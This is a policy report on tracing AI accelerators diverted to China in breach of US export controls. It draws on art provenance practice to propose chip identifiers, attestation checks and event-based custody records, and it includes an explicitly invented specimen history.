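# Tracking diverted AI chips with chain-of-custody records: what art provenance research suggests

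## How AI chips are diverted and what a provenance record is

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H200 or B300. Companies usually buy it already mounted in a server. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful accelerators to China since October 2022, but many have reached China through resellers, shell companies and false paperwork. This is usually called diversion, which means moving a controlled item to a place, user or use that its export authorisation does not allow.

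Tracing a diverted chip means finding out who had it, when, and who had it next. Museums, auction houses and the heirs of dispossessed collectors have long asked the same questions about paintings and antiquities. They assemble the answers into a provenance, the documented history of an object's ownership from its origin to the present. The comparison in this report draws on the literatures on chip smuggling and art provenance, which have developed separately.

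### From wafer to scrap

Nvidia designs its accelerators, and other companies manufacture them. A foundry, mostly TSMC in Taiwan, prints many copies of the design onto a silicon wafer. A packaging plant cuts up the wafer and joins the pieces to stacks of fast memory to make working accelerators. A contract manufacturer mounts each accelerator on a circuit board, often alongside seven others, and a server maker such as Supermicro, Dell or Asus builds the board into a chassis with ordinary processors, power supplies and cooling. Up to this point, only a handful of companies have held the chip, and Nvidia does business with most of them.

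Once the server is finished, the number of possible holders grows quickly. The largest cloud companies buy directly from Nvidia or a server maker, while smaller customers go through a distributor or reseller. A freight forwarder carries the machine and may leave it in a warehouse on the way. The buyer may install it in its own building or in rented space in someone else's data centre, whose operator then holds a machine it does not own. The owner may then rent out the computing power to a third company that never handles the hardware. Some years later, the owner sells the server to a second-hand dealer or pays a recycler to strip it for parts and shred the rest.

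AI chips are expensive for their size. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites one smuggler's reported order of 2,400 Nvidia H100s for $120 million. That is $50,000 a chip, or $400,000 for a server holding eight.

Diversion happens mostly after servers leave the manufacturer. CNAS describes two routes. In one, shell companies buy modest quantities from resellers in third countries and ship them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud provider in a third country, order large volumes directly from server builders or chip makers, and send on only some of the order, so that the front company has genuine servers to run. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, also found universities acquiring restricted chips. The concealment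 can be crude. Chinese sellers told reporters that they relabelled shipments as tea or toys. US chip firms often do not know where their products end up, and Grunewald and Fist think the law gives them little reason to find out, because an exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation.

### What the export rules restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls, which cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment out of the United States. BIS's *Guidance on reexports* (2015) defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another. BIS's *Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within a single foreign country. A sale can therefore violate the controls even if the server never leaves its rack, for instance if a cloud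 company in Singapore sells it to a firm with headquarters in China.

A licence is the bureau's permission for a transaction. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item's technical classification, the country it is going to, who will use it, and for what. According to the BIS guidance, a US-origin item remains subject to the rules however many times it is resold or moved. Most accelerators are made in Taiwan, but the rules also cover foreign-made goods that are the direct product of certain US technology. For advanced computing chips, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this coverage is worldwide.

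The licence application distinguishes several parties who might all be called "the customer". BIS defines the purchaser as the person abroad who makes the deal. An intermediate consignee, such as a forwarding agent, takes possession of the goods to pass them along. The ultimate consignee receives them, and the end user is the person who receives and uses them. One company may fill more than one of these roles, though a forwarding agent can never be the end user. Much diversion consists of giving a false name for the end user.

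When no licence is required, nobody fills in the form. For years, a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore with no Chinese parent company could generally obtain accelerators without a licence. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed this gap in November for those two countries and three others, and also restricted large-scale rental to Chinese companies.

Finding a controlled chip in China does not prove that anyone broke the law. Chinese companies could have stockpiled Nvidia's A100 before the October 2022 ban. An H100 is much more suspicious because it came out after the controls took effect. For H200-class chips, legality depends on the route. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of applications to export them from the United States to China, but reexports and in-country transfers still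 face a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS expects to refuse. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample from each licensed shipment. A Shanghai data centre could therefore hold two identical H200s, one lawful because it came through the United States with a licence and the other unlawful because it came from Malaysia without one, and only their histories would distinguish them.

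### How many chips are diverted

Nobody has counted the diverted chips, so the published figures come from models built largely on press reports and indictments. Grunewald and Fist estimate that around 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They repeatedly simulated the two smuggling routes, randomly drawing the number of front companies and the size of their orders from ranges based on reported cases. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though they call the data patchy and probably unreliable.

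The newest full estimate is *Diversion and resale*, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in April 2026. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, so one of Nvidia's newer B200s counts as more than one H100. Epoch's median estimate for everything smuggled through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median in physical chips is about 466,000.

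Epoch estimated the number from both the export side and the Chinese side. For the export side, it listed alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, and scaled the result up for cases that never came to light. The scaling matters most, and it rests on an analogy with other hidden activity. Epoch assumes that about a quarter of diversion has surfaced, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent for this share, while a note gives 10 to 60 per cent. For the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 for 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, generally between 204 and 12,000. It then added an allowance for chips that bypass the open market. The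 median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents from the export side and 700,000 from the Chinese side.

That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch took much of its seller model from CNAS and some of the same chips appear on both sides of the calculation. An earlier figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, also started from the CNAS estimate. Two entries make up nearly nine tenths of the list of known cases: servers from Supermicro, and some 50,000 chips that Nvidia failed to find when it audited Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of the company's chips. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 went to China, which would shrink the list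 by more than a third.

Other evidence suggests that the true number could be higher. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two countries' customs statistics for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Such gaps can have innocent causes, such as goods shipped through a third port, but this evidence does not depend on what reporters or prosecutors uncovered. Grunewald also cites a report in The Information, based on two people's accounts, that one broker helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That would be about half of Epoch's central count for the entire trade, although the overlap with Megaspeed's purchases is unclear.

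The evidence reasonably suggests that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled, but any more exact figure is uncertain. The smuggled share of China's computing power is even less certain, because it also depends on the total. Epoch's estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's compute by Epoch's own reckoning. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Against that total, the smuggled share would be closer to a quarter.

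### Provenance, ownership and custody

A provenance records who has owned an object. Custody is physical possession, which may lie with a shipper, a warehouse or a borrower. A chain of custody is an unbroken, dated record of everyone who held an object and of each handover. Ownership and custody can change independently for years. A collector who has lent a painting to a museum may sell it while it hangs there, which adds an owner to the provenance although the painting has not moved. If the museum sends the painting to a restorer and gets it back, custody changes twice while the owner stays the same.

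Chips are often owned by one party and held by another. Grunewald describes Chinese financing filings in which Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. According to the filings, the servers belong to a drone distributor and previously belonged to a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, a provenance in the art historian's sense would list the liquor seller's subsidiary and the drone distributor, and a chain of custody would add whoever runs the data centre. Moonshot might appear in neither record, because it has not bought the servers and may never have had physical possession of them.

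Export law depends on who uses a chip. Art records have no regular place for a user, because who looks at a painting rarely matters legally. A custody record for AI chips would need to list the user alongside the owner and the holder, and would need a new entry whenever the user changed, even if the chips stayed where they were.

### Three kinds of art case

Provenance researchers deal with several different wrongs, and the differences affect what a record has to prove.

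Theft is the most familiar case. It resembles the forced sales that Jewish owners made under Nazi persecution, where a signed contract and a payment may exist but the seller had no real choice. In both cases, someone lost property against their will, and the researcher tries to establish who owned the object before the loss and whether they gave it up freely. The remedy is to return the object to the owner or the heirs, or to reach a settlement with them. Some evidence from before the loss often survives, such as an inventory, an insurance list or a photograph of the picture on a dining room wall.

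Looting from the ground leaves no such trace. When diggers take a vase from an unexcavated tomb, no inventory lists it, because nobody knew it existed. In many countries the state legally owns buried antiquities, so the digging is also theft from the state, but the state cannot describe what it has lost. Researchers instead look for the earliest record of the vase above ground and ask whether it had lawfully left its country by that date.

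Illegal export is a different matter, because the exporter may legally own the work. Suppose a family inherits a painting, or a collector buys one at a public sale, in a country that requires a permit to export such works. The owner ships it without a permit, or lies to get one. The owner has broken the law by exporting the painting, but may still get it back if it is returned to the country.

A diverted accelerator most resembles an illegally exported painting. Each buyer normally paid the seller for the chip, and it is unlawful because of where it went or who uses it. Unlike a vase taken from a tomb, it has a paper trail that starts at the factory. Diverted chips and illegally exported paintings can also sometimes be sold openly in the country where they arrive. Courts have generally declined to enforce another country's export laws for art unless a treaty or statute requires them to. Epoch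 notes that selling controlled chips is not illegal within China, which helps explain why sellers there advertise them online.

The comparison with art is imperfect. An art export permit usually covers a single border crossing, whereas US controls apply to a chip through every later sale. In-country transfers have no close counterpart in art. Title to a diverted chip may also be less secure than the receipts suggest, because a buyer who lies about the end user obtains the chip by deception, and in many legal systems the deceived seller can undo the sale. Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud in a case involving $390 million of server transactions.

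Illegally exported chips are hard to trace mainly because no owner has been robbed. A family whose painting was stolen reports the theft, keeps photographs and may search for generations. When an accelerator is illegally exported to Shenzhen, the seller has been paid, the broker has taken a margin and the user has the chip. The injured party is a government that never held the chip, and the people who know most about each handover have the least reason to record it.

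## Tying a record to one particular object

A custody record is useful only if an investigator can match it to one object. An invoice for "one Nvidia H200" fits any H200, whether or not it reached China lawfully. Provenance researchers have the same problem with prints, bronzes and porcelain, which workshops often made in multiples. Museums, dealers and police have developed fairly detailed methods for matching records to individual objects.

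### How art records describe an object

The usual standard is Object ID, a list of the minimum information needed to identify a work of art or an antique. The J. Paul Getty Trust started the project in 1993 and launched the standard in 1997, according to *Object ID*, a history by the International Council of Museums. To decide what to include, the Getty surveyed museums, police, customs agencies, dealers, appraisers and insurers. The largest survey drew more than a thousand responses from 84 countries and dependencies (Thornes, Dorrell and Lie, *Introduction to Object ID*, 1999). The standard has nine categories: type of object, materials and techniques, measurements, inscriptions and markings, distinguishing features, title, subject, date or period, and maker. A record should also include photographs and a short written description.

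Most of these categories only narrow the search, since two casts of the same bronze share a maker, a title and a height. Distinguishing features are more useful for identifying one object. These include damage, repairs and accidents of manufacture, such as cracks in a paint surface or an air bubble in cast metal. Elements of the design are a poor choice because copies share them. Thornes and colleagues recommend recording at least two features for a print. They also warn against relying on features at the edge of a picture, which an owner can trim off, or on restorations, which may change. For objects made in quantity, they note that a serial number or the position of a maker's mark may be the only difference between two examples.

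Two people can also describe the same object so differently that a search fails. In one case, the person who entered a stolen view of Lincoln into a police database called it a townscape. The person who later searched for the recovered painting typed "cathedral" and did not find it. Measurements can also mislead, because auction houses and dealers normally measure the part of a picture visible inside the frame, while museums often measure the whole canvas. Photographs help with both problems, but somebody has to take them before the theft. Thornes and colleagues wrote in 1999 that very few objects had been documented well enough to help recover them.

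The back of a painting often holds better evidence than the front. Dealers, collectors and exhibition organisers have long put labels, stamps and stock numbers on frames and stretchers, the wooden supports behind a canvas. The numbers are useful mainly because they lead to other records, such as a line in a dealer's stock book. They are rarely unique, since two museums can easily use the same inventory number, so a researcher also has to work out whose number it is.

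Some of the most useful codes come from the Einsatzstab Reichsleiter Rosenberg (ERR), a Nazi agency that plundered art in occupied France and Belgium. It processed its loot at the Jeu de Paume in central Paris between late 1940 and August 1944. The ERR Project's *The Einsatzstab Reichsleiter Rosenberg (ERR)* describes how the agency's art specialists inventoried each collection and gave every object a code with letters for the collection and a running number. Staff typed the code and a description onto a card, and the ERR Project's *How to Use the Database* explains that these cards are the basis of today's searchable database.

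The blog Plundered Art describes a supposedly ownerless painting by the French artist Prud'hon that was labelled "KS 538 – 6432". US authorities had assigned the number 6432 at the Munich Central Collecting Point, where they registered recovered art after the war. That number did not identify an owner, but the painting also had an ERR code, SEL 531. The ERR used SEL for anything it took from the Seligmann family, who were antiques dealers. The Jacques Seligmann Company got the painting back in January 1948.

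A wrong code would have sent the researchers to the wrong family. Plundered Art describes the Jeu de Paume staff as ill-equipped to process thousands of objects carefully. It traces a problem with a de Chirico painting to the painting's registration in March 1941, when two confiscated collections arrived three days apart.

### Unrecorded antiquities and numbered chips

All of these methods assume that somebody described or marked the object before it went missing, which nobody has done for an antiquity dug up illegally. Thornes and colleagues cite the Sevso Treasure, fourteen pieces of fourth-century Roman silver, as an example of how hard it can be to establish which country an object came from. Croatia, Hungary and Lebanon have all claimed it. The pieces are easy to recognise, but no record shows where they were dug up.

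Unlike artworks, two H200 AI accelerators look alike, with no brushstroke or casting flaw that a buyer could check. But Nvidia gives each one a unique identity when it is made, so every lawful chip has a first record that predates any motive to falsify it. An investigator who finds a chip in the wrong country can start from that record and work forward to the point where the chip left its authorised route.

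An identifying number makes a chip much easier to tie to a record than a looted antiquity, but only if the number stays with the hardware and somebody can read it.

### The identifiers in a server

A server with eight accelerators contains several layers of identifiers. The innermost is a secret key in the silicon. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) used patents, presentations, source code and experiments to reconstruct how the security system of Nvidia's H100 works. They report that Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into fuses on the chip during manufacture, and that only a security processor inside the chip can use it. Nvidia also issues a certificate that others can read to identify the device.

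Software can read another identifier, called the UUID. Nvidia's documentation for nvidia-smi, a command-line tool for administrators, describes the UUID as globally unique and unchangeable, and says it does not correspond to any physical label on the board.

The circuit board has its own serial number. In a typical eight-accelerator server, each accelerator sits on a removable module, and the modules plug into a shared baseboard with a separate serial number. *How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU* (Nvidia, 2023) lists several ways to find the circuit board's number. A person can read it from a sticker or scan the bar code. An administrator can get it from nvidia-smi or, on some machines, from the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for running the server remotely. Consumer cards may be an exception. In the developer forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*,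 a user found that GeForce gaming boards always seemed to return "N/A".

Finally, the server maker gives the whole chassis a serial number and a printed label. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) shows that software can read the chassis serial number from an accelerator, along with the accelerator's slot and position. On machines that supply this information, someone can check which accelerators are in which server without opening the lid.

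| Identifier | Who can read it | How it parts from the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key in the silicon | Nobody directly, but a verifier can test for it while the chip is running | It stays with the chip, short of an expert physical attack |
| UUID | Anyone with suitable access to the running server | It stays with the chip |
| Board serial number | Anyone who can see the sticker, or an administrator of the running server | The sticker can peel off, and a repairer could move the chip to another board |
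| Chassis serial number | Anyone who can see the label, or an administrator | A technician moves the module to another server |

The identifiers that are easiest to read are also the easiest to separate from the chip. A customs officer can scan the label on a chassis in seconds, but the label does not show which accelerators are inside, and a smuggler can move it to a different machine.

People at different points in the chain also see different numbers. The current version of Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results of its remote identity check, includes a "universal entity ID" for the accelerator but no board or chassis serial number. A warehouse photograph of a sticker and a signed response from a data centre could refer to the same chip without anyone being able to tell. To connect them, a custody record needs all the identifiers for each accelerator, preferably entered at the factory.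 An administrator could match them later on a running server, but one who works for a smuggler has reason to falsify them.

### How a chip proves its identity

Anyone can copy a serial number, but attestation is harder to fake because the chip has to sign a fresh challenge with a private key that is kept on the chip. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature.

Nvidia built attestation for confidential computing, to give customers who rent a machine proof that its owner cannot see or alter their data. Identifying a particular chip is a by-product. Attestation messages follow DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), an industry standard for checking the identity and firmware of components inside a computer. DMTF (2026) announced in March that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had adopted a slightly earlier version. Nvidia also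 uses SPDM for network devices, so a server's record could include those as well as its accelerators.

For an H100, as Gu and colleagues and Nvidia's documentation describe it, the check works as follows:

1. The verifier, a program acting for whoever wants the proof, generates a random number called a nonce and sends it to the server. The server's driver passes it to the accelerator.
2. The accelerator produces a report containing the nonce and a set of hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings. It signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives when it starts up. The permanent identity key signs a certificate for this attestation key, which ties the report to one particular chip.
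3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates leading from the attestation key, through the device's identity, to Nvidia's root certificate. It substitutes its own copy of the root, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one. It also asks an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
4. The verifier checks the signature on the report and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
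5. It compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes for genuine firmware.

The nonce prevents someone from recording a valid answer and replaying it after the chip is gone. SPDM adds protection because the signature covers the messages exchanged as well as the nonce, according to the code comments in *Support SPDM challenge*, a proposed addition to the Linux kernel.

Art has a rough equivalent. Thornes and colleagues advise owners of famous works to keep some distinguishing features secret. If someone claims to have the stolen painting and demands a ransom, the police can ask what is in the top left corner of the back of the canvas. However, anyone who has seen the back once can always answer that question, whereas a chip's answer to one challenge is useless for the next.

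A successful attestation shows that a particular chip responded after the verifier created the nonce. It does not show who owns the chip or who is using it. It does not even show that the chip is in the building under inspection, because a dishonest operator could relay the challenge to a server in another country and return a genuine signature. Inspectors need other methods to confirm the chip's location.

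Attestation cannot identify a chip that is switched off, because the chip has to start up to derive its attestation key and an inspector has no practical way of reading the permanent key from outside. This seriously limits attestation's use for tracking diversion, since many handovers take place while servers are switched off in transit or in storage. An inspector at a port has to either rely on the labels or unpack the server, connect it and start it.

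Being offline is less of an obstacle. Nvidia's *User Guide* explains that software on the server collects the evidence, which someone can save and verify later or somewhere else. An auditor could take a nonce into an isolated data centre on a memory stick and bring the signed report out. The report would prove only that the chip responded between when the nonce was created and when the auditor returned. The operator could still ship the chip away later that day.

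Verification can also fail for reasons unrelated to the chip. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, the verifier can run locally or through Nvidia's cloud service. Intel offers a verification service that passes GPU evidence to Nvidia's service, and Intel warns that its service returns no result when Nvidia's is unavailable. A long delay can also make the nonce expire. A missing result is therefore weak evidence of diversion. The server may instead have a broken power supply, or its owner may have declined to run the software.

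### When a server is broken up

Suppose a cloud company owns a server with eight accelerator modules and sells it in parts. A university buys four of the modules and a drug company buys three. A used-equipment dealer buys the chassis, the baseboard and the last module.

Before the sale, a complete record would have ten linked entries: one for the chassis, one for the baseboard and one for each of the eight modules. The baseboard's entry would list the chassis as its parent. Each module's entry would list the baseboard as its parent, along with the module's identifiers, position on the baseboard and installation date. If the original seller recorded only the chassis number, the cloud company needs to read the other numbers before it takes the server apart. Afterwards, it may be impossible to tell which modules were inside unless Nvidia or the server maker kept a list.

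When the sale goes through, the cloud company closes the links between the baseboard and the seven modules that are leaving, and enters the date. It names the university as the owner of four of them and the drug company as the owner of three. The remaining module stays linked to the baseboard and chassis, and all three parts get the dealer as their new owner. The company can then check that the modules in the new entries add up to eight:

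4 + 3 + 1 = 8

Each module's record must also include its earlier history, including its time in the old server, because an investigator may later need to know whether the original export was lawful.

Two mistakes could make the record hide smuggling. If the cloud company updates only the chassis entry, the dealer will appear to own eight accelerators when it has one, and the other seven can go anywhere without leaving a gap in the paperwork. If the company gives all three buyers a copy of the original invoice for eight, there will be paperwork for 24 accelerators, and smugglers could use the paperwork for the 16 that do not exist as cover for real ones. A record that gives each module its own entry, with only one parent at a time, would expose both mistakes.

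The university might next install its four modules in a server that already contains four others. The new server's record then needs links to eight modules with two different histories. Thornes and colleagues discuss a similar object, a gold bracelet set with thirteen engraved stones, and advise recording both the date of the stones and the date of the setting. Most of the stones are Roman, from the first to third centuries, but a jeweller mounted them in about 1820. A provenance that started with the jeweller would be accurate for the bracelet but would omit some 1,500 years of the stones' history. Similarly, even a flawless record for the university's new chassis would not show where its accelerators had been before.

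The buyers can check some of this themselves once their modules are running. Nvidia's *Introduction* to its attestation results explains that the verifier returns an overall result and a separate set of claims for each device, so the university can match each of its four modules to its record without needing the four that went elsewhere. If the new server supplies chassis information, each module should also report the new chassis number, which would reveal any entry that still placed the module in the old server.

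Ordinary repairs require the same updates. When a technician replaces a failed module, the server's owner, location and printed label stay the same, but one of its eight accelerators is now a different chip. The old one may be on its way to a repair depot in another country, and it needs its own entry.

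## Recording each change of hands

An investigator who has matched a record to one accelerator still needs to know who has held the chip since it left the factory. Museums record who has held a painting in a short, heavily punctuated paragraph or, more recently, in structured data that a computer can search. Either form could hold a chip's history with a few extra fields.

### How museums write a provenance

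A museum provenance is a list of owners. Each entry gives a name and, where known, the place, the dates and how the owner got the object, for instance by purchase or inheritance. Many museums follow the conventions of the American Alliance of Museums (AAM), which published a guide by Nancy Yeide, Konstantin Akinsha and Amy Walsh in 2001. Bailey (2001) noted in a review, *The AAM guide to provenance research*, that curators were then searching their collections for art looted by the Nazis.

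Cataloguing instructions from the University of Texas summarise the AAM's rules. The list starts with the earliest known owner. A semicolon between two owners means the work passed directly from one to the other, while a full stop means it did not, or that nobody knows whether it did. Dealers, auction houses and agents go in parentheses to distinguish them from private owners. The cataloguer writes "possibly" or "probably" before an uncertain claim and explains the doubt in a footnote. Footnotes also give the sources.

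Édouard Manet's painting *Spring* shows how this works. Linked Art, a shared format for museum data, uses it as a running example, and under the AAM's rules the same facts would read:

> Édouard Manet; sold to Antonin Proust, 1883. Jean-Baptiste Faure; (Galerie Durand-Ruel, Paris and New York), 1907; Oliver Payne, 1909.

Faure owned the painting after Proust, but the full stop after 1883 means there may have been another owner in between. The other transfers were direct.

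Some museums add marks of their own. The Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam uses an ellipsis for a gap in the chain and a question mark before an uncertain transfer, according to *Provenance patterns*, a reference page for searching the museum's records. It puts references in curly brackets beside the claims they support.

### Provenance as data

Such paragraphs are easy to read, but a computer cannot reliably search thousands of them. The American Alliance of Museums' *Taking A Fresh Look At Provenance* (2016) described Elysa, a tool then in development to help museums write provenance in a structured, standard way. Linked Art replaces the paragraph with a series of events. It builds on the CIDOC Conceptual Reference Model (CRM), a general model for museum information that treats legal title and physical custody separately.

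In Linked Art's *Object Provenance*, one event can have several parts. Proust's purchase from Manet, for example, includes an acquisition, which transfers ownership of the painting to Proust, and a payment of 3,000 francs to Manet. Other events might include a transfer of custody or a physical move. Each date has an earliest and a latest possible value. If a researcher cannot date an event, the record can still place it before or after another one, as with Faure's acquisition. Linked Art also has a category for unknown transfers, because an old letter may report only that a painting "went to the museum", which could mean a sale, a loan or a delivery.

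Changes of custody are separate events from changes of ownership. Linked Art's *Loans, Thefts, Losses and other Changes of Custody* treats a loan as two events, one when the object leaves and one when it returns. A theft changes the custodian but not the owner, and a loss is a transfer of custody with no recipient. An owner who sends a painting to auction gives up custody first and ownership later, if at all. CIDOC CRM's *Issue 516* gives an example from about 1716, when Johann Matthäus von Merian handed a seaside view to an auction house to sell.

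Linked Art's *Objects* takes the current owner from the most recent acquisition and the current custodian from the most recent transfer of custody. If someone sells a chip and nobody records the sale, a database built this way would keep listing the previous owner, with no sign that anything is missing.

### An event record for a chip

Nearly all of these parts carry over to accelerators. The table sets out a possible event record with the closest equivalent in art.

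| Field | What to enter | Closest equivalent in art |
|---|---|---|
| Object | All the accelerator's identifiers, and the baseboard and chassis that contain it | Object ID description |
| Event | Sale, delivery, rental, repair, loss, scrapping or unknown transfer | Manner of transfer |
| Date | Earliest and latest possible times | Date range |
| Owner | Legal owner before and after | Acquisition |
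| Holder | Company with physical possession before and after | Transfer of custody |
| Location | Address before and after | Movement |
| End user | Company using the chip before and after, with its headquarters and those of its ultimate parent | None |
| Authorisation | Licence number, or the reason nobody needed a licence | Export permit |
| Evidence | A document for each claim, and who produced it | Footnote |

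The end-user field includes the parent company because US controls also apply to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

An empty field could mean that the holder stayed the same, that nobody checked, or that the person filling in the form forgot it. The AAM's full stop is similarly ambiguous, since it covers both a known break and a possible one. A chip record should therefore have separate entries for "no change" and "not known".

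A bulk order should be recorded as one event with a separate acquisition for each accelerator. Linked Art does this for artworks: if a collector buys three paintings from a dealer at once, it records one event with three acquisitions. An order for 32 servers with eight accelerators each would therefore be one event with 256 acquisitions. A factory that already scans serial numbers could produce these entries automatically.

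### A specimen history

The following invented history traces one accelerator from the foundry to its second owner after the server maker. All the transactions are lawful. The server maker also mounts the accelerator on its module, which keeps the table short.

| Date | Event | Owner afterwards | Holder afterwards | Location | End user | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The foundry sends the wafer to a packaging plant | Chip designer | Packaging plant | Taichung, Taiwan | None yet | Wafer lot record, delivery note |
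| 15 March 2027 | The designer sells the finished accelerator to a server maker, and the plant delivers it | Server maker | Server maker | Taoyuan, Taiwan | None yet | Invoice, identity certificate, build record |
| 10 May 2027 | The server maker sells the server to a cloud company and gives it to a freight forwarder | Cloud company | Freight forwarder | In transit to Japan | Cloud company | Invoice, end-user statement, air waybill |
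| 14 May 2027 | The forwarder delivers the server to a data centre | Cloud company | Data centre operator | Osaka, Japan | Cloud company | Signed receipt, attestation at first start |
| 1 September 2027 | The cloud company rents the whole server to a drug company | Cloud company | Data centre operator | Osaka, Japan | Drug company | Rental contract |
| 31 August 2029 | The rental ends | Cloud company | Data centre operator | Osaka, Japan | Cloud company | Closing invoice |
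| 8 October 2029 | The cloud company sells the accelerator module to a university, which collects it | University | University | Kyoto, Japan | University | Invoice with module serial number, attestation in the new server |

The accelerator has five changes of holder but only three changes of owner. The rental changes neither, although for two years a different company uses the chip. A conventional museum entry would be much shorter:

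> Chip designer, 2027; (server maker, Taoyuan), 2027; cloud company, Osaka, 2027; university, Kyoto, 2029.

That version is correct but leaves out the packaging plant, the forwarder, the data centre operator and the drug company. Museums rarely need such details. Getty's *Ownership/Collecting History*, part of a cataloguing standard, explains that ownership records help to establish who made a work and show patterns in collecting. An unbroken provenance may also support a work's authenticity. The names of shippers and warehouses add little to any of this. For a diverted chip, those names may be the most useful in the file, because the server can disappear between the seller's loading dock and the buyer's address.

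The last entry also closes the module's link to the old server.

### Records the law already requires

Much of the evidence in the specimen would exist anyway. BIS's *Part 762*, the record-keeping part of the US Export Administration Regulations, covers exports from the United States, any known reexports, in-country transfers and diversions of those items, and other transactions subject to the regulations. As of June 2026, it requires companies to keep contracts, correspondence, financial records and export control documents. They must also keep records of filings in the Automated Export System, where exporters declare shipments leaving the United States, and any statement by the buyer or consignee about the goods' destination.

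The recordkeeping duty applies to anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in a transaction, including a forwarding agent, and to anyone in any country whom another provision of the regulations requires to keep records. Each keeps only the documents it made or received. The records of a single sale may therefore be split among the seller, the forwarder and the buyer, and nobody has to assemble them. BIS can demand these records from companies in the United States or abroad. A separate rule, quoted by the freight company C.H. Robinson, lets the Census Bureau, customs and other agencies ask for export filings, invoices, orders and packing lists for five years.

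The retention period under Part 762 is also five years, counted from the latest of the export, any *known* reexport, transfer or diversion, or any other end to the transaction. An exporter that doesn't know its goods were resold can therefore have a shorter duty than one that does. Suppose a US company exported a server in June 2025 and the buyer resold it in another country in October 2026. The exporter must keep its records until October 2031 if it knows about the resale, but may be free to destroy them in June 2030 if it does not.

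The regulations are less helpful to an investigator who starts from a serial number. Exporters must keep the serial numbers of certain guns they ship, but Part 762 does not require this for accelerators. Companies that store documents as digital images must be able to find a transaction's records by the name of a party, a country or a document's reference number, but not by serial number. Part 762 also does not require exporters to keep inspection certificates or most warranty certificates, though a warranty can connect one machine to one customer. Exporters must keep warranty certificates for guns if they were issued for foreign addresses.

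Part 762 also includes a special rule for Libya that requires more detailed records. Holders of certain Treasury licences must record when and how they shipped each item, where in Libya they expect it to be used, and who else may have temporary access to it. They must also record when it was used up, destroyed, reexported or returned. The rule applies only to items that needed a licence for Libya as of April 2004, but the facts it lists are close to the specimen's columns. BIS has since amended Part 762 through the November 2026 rule on remote access.

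### Handovers that nobody has to report

Keeping a record is different from sending it to the government, though some reporting already exists at the factory end of the chain. In the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS told foundries to vet new customers before supplying chips that might reach the control thresholds, and to report more about transactions with newer, higher-risk customers. The rule addresses foundries making chips for disguised buyers and does not track finished servers after an ordinary sale.

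In the specimen, BIS would not automatically hear about anything after the chip left the factory. The server goes from Taiwan to Japan, so nobody files a US export declaration. Taiwanese and Japanese customs would normally receive their own declarations, but these need not list the accelerators inside the server. BIS does not require a licence for Japan, so neither the sale to the cloud company nor the later sale to the university needs an application. The delivery to the data centre and the rental to the drug company also go unreported. The same would be true if the cloud company moved the server to another building in Japan, sent a module for repair or had it shredded.

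The gap is smaller in the countries that worry BIS most. Since November 2026, a resale within Malaysia or Singapore has generally needed a licence, so someone must name the parties in an application. Sales to companies with US headquarters are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting conditions. Renting out computing power can also require a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the new control applies when a data centre starts providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original sale. Smaller rentals fall below the threshold.

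### The proposal for transfer notices

CNAS proposed in 2025 that BIS require a notice whenever more than 100 controlled items change owner or location and the transaction involves a foreign place or company. Whoever starts the transaction would have a month to send BIS a standard form. BIS would keep the answers in a database, a limited form of central register, and use them to look for diversion. The notice would be required even for sales that don't need a licence.

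CNAS argues that BIS could do this under its existing powers and without a larger budget. Large sellers probably track most of the information already and could automate the reports, while small distributors could fill in the forms by hand. A distributor in a third country would have a reason to comply because failing to report would violate US export rules. BIS could also put an offender on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to US technology, and advise Nvidia to stop supplying that company. There is some precedent, since BIS requires exporters to report after shipping high-performance computers to certain countries.

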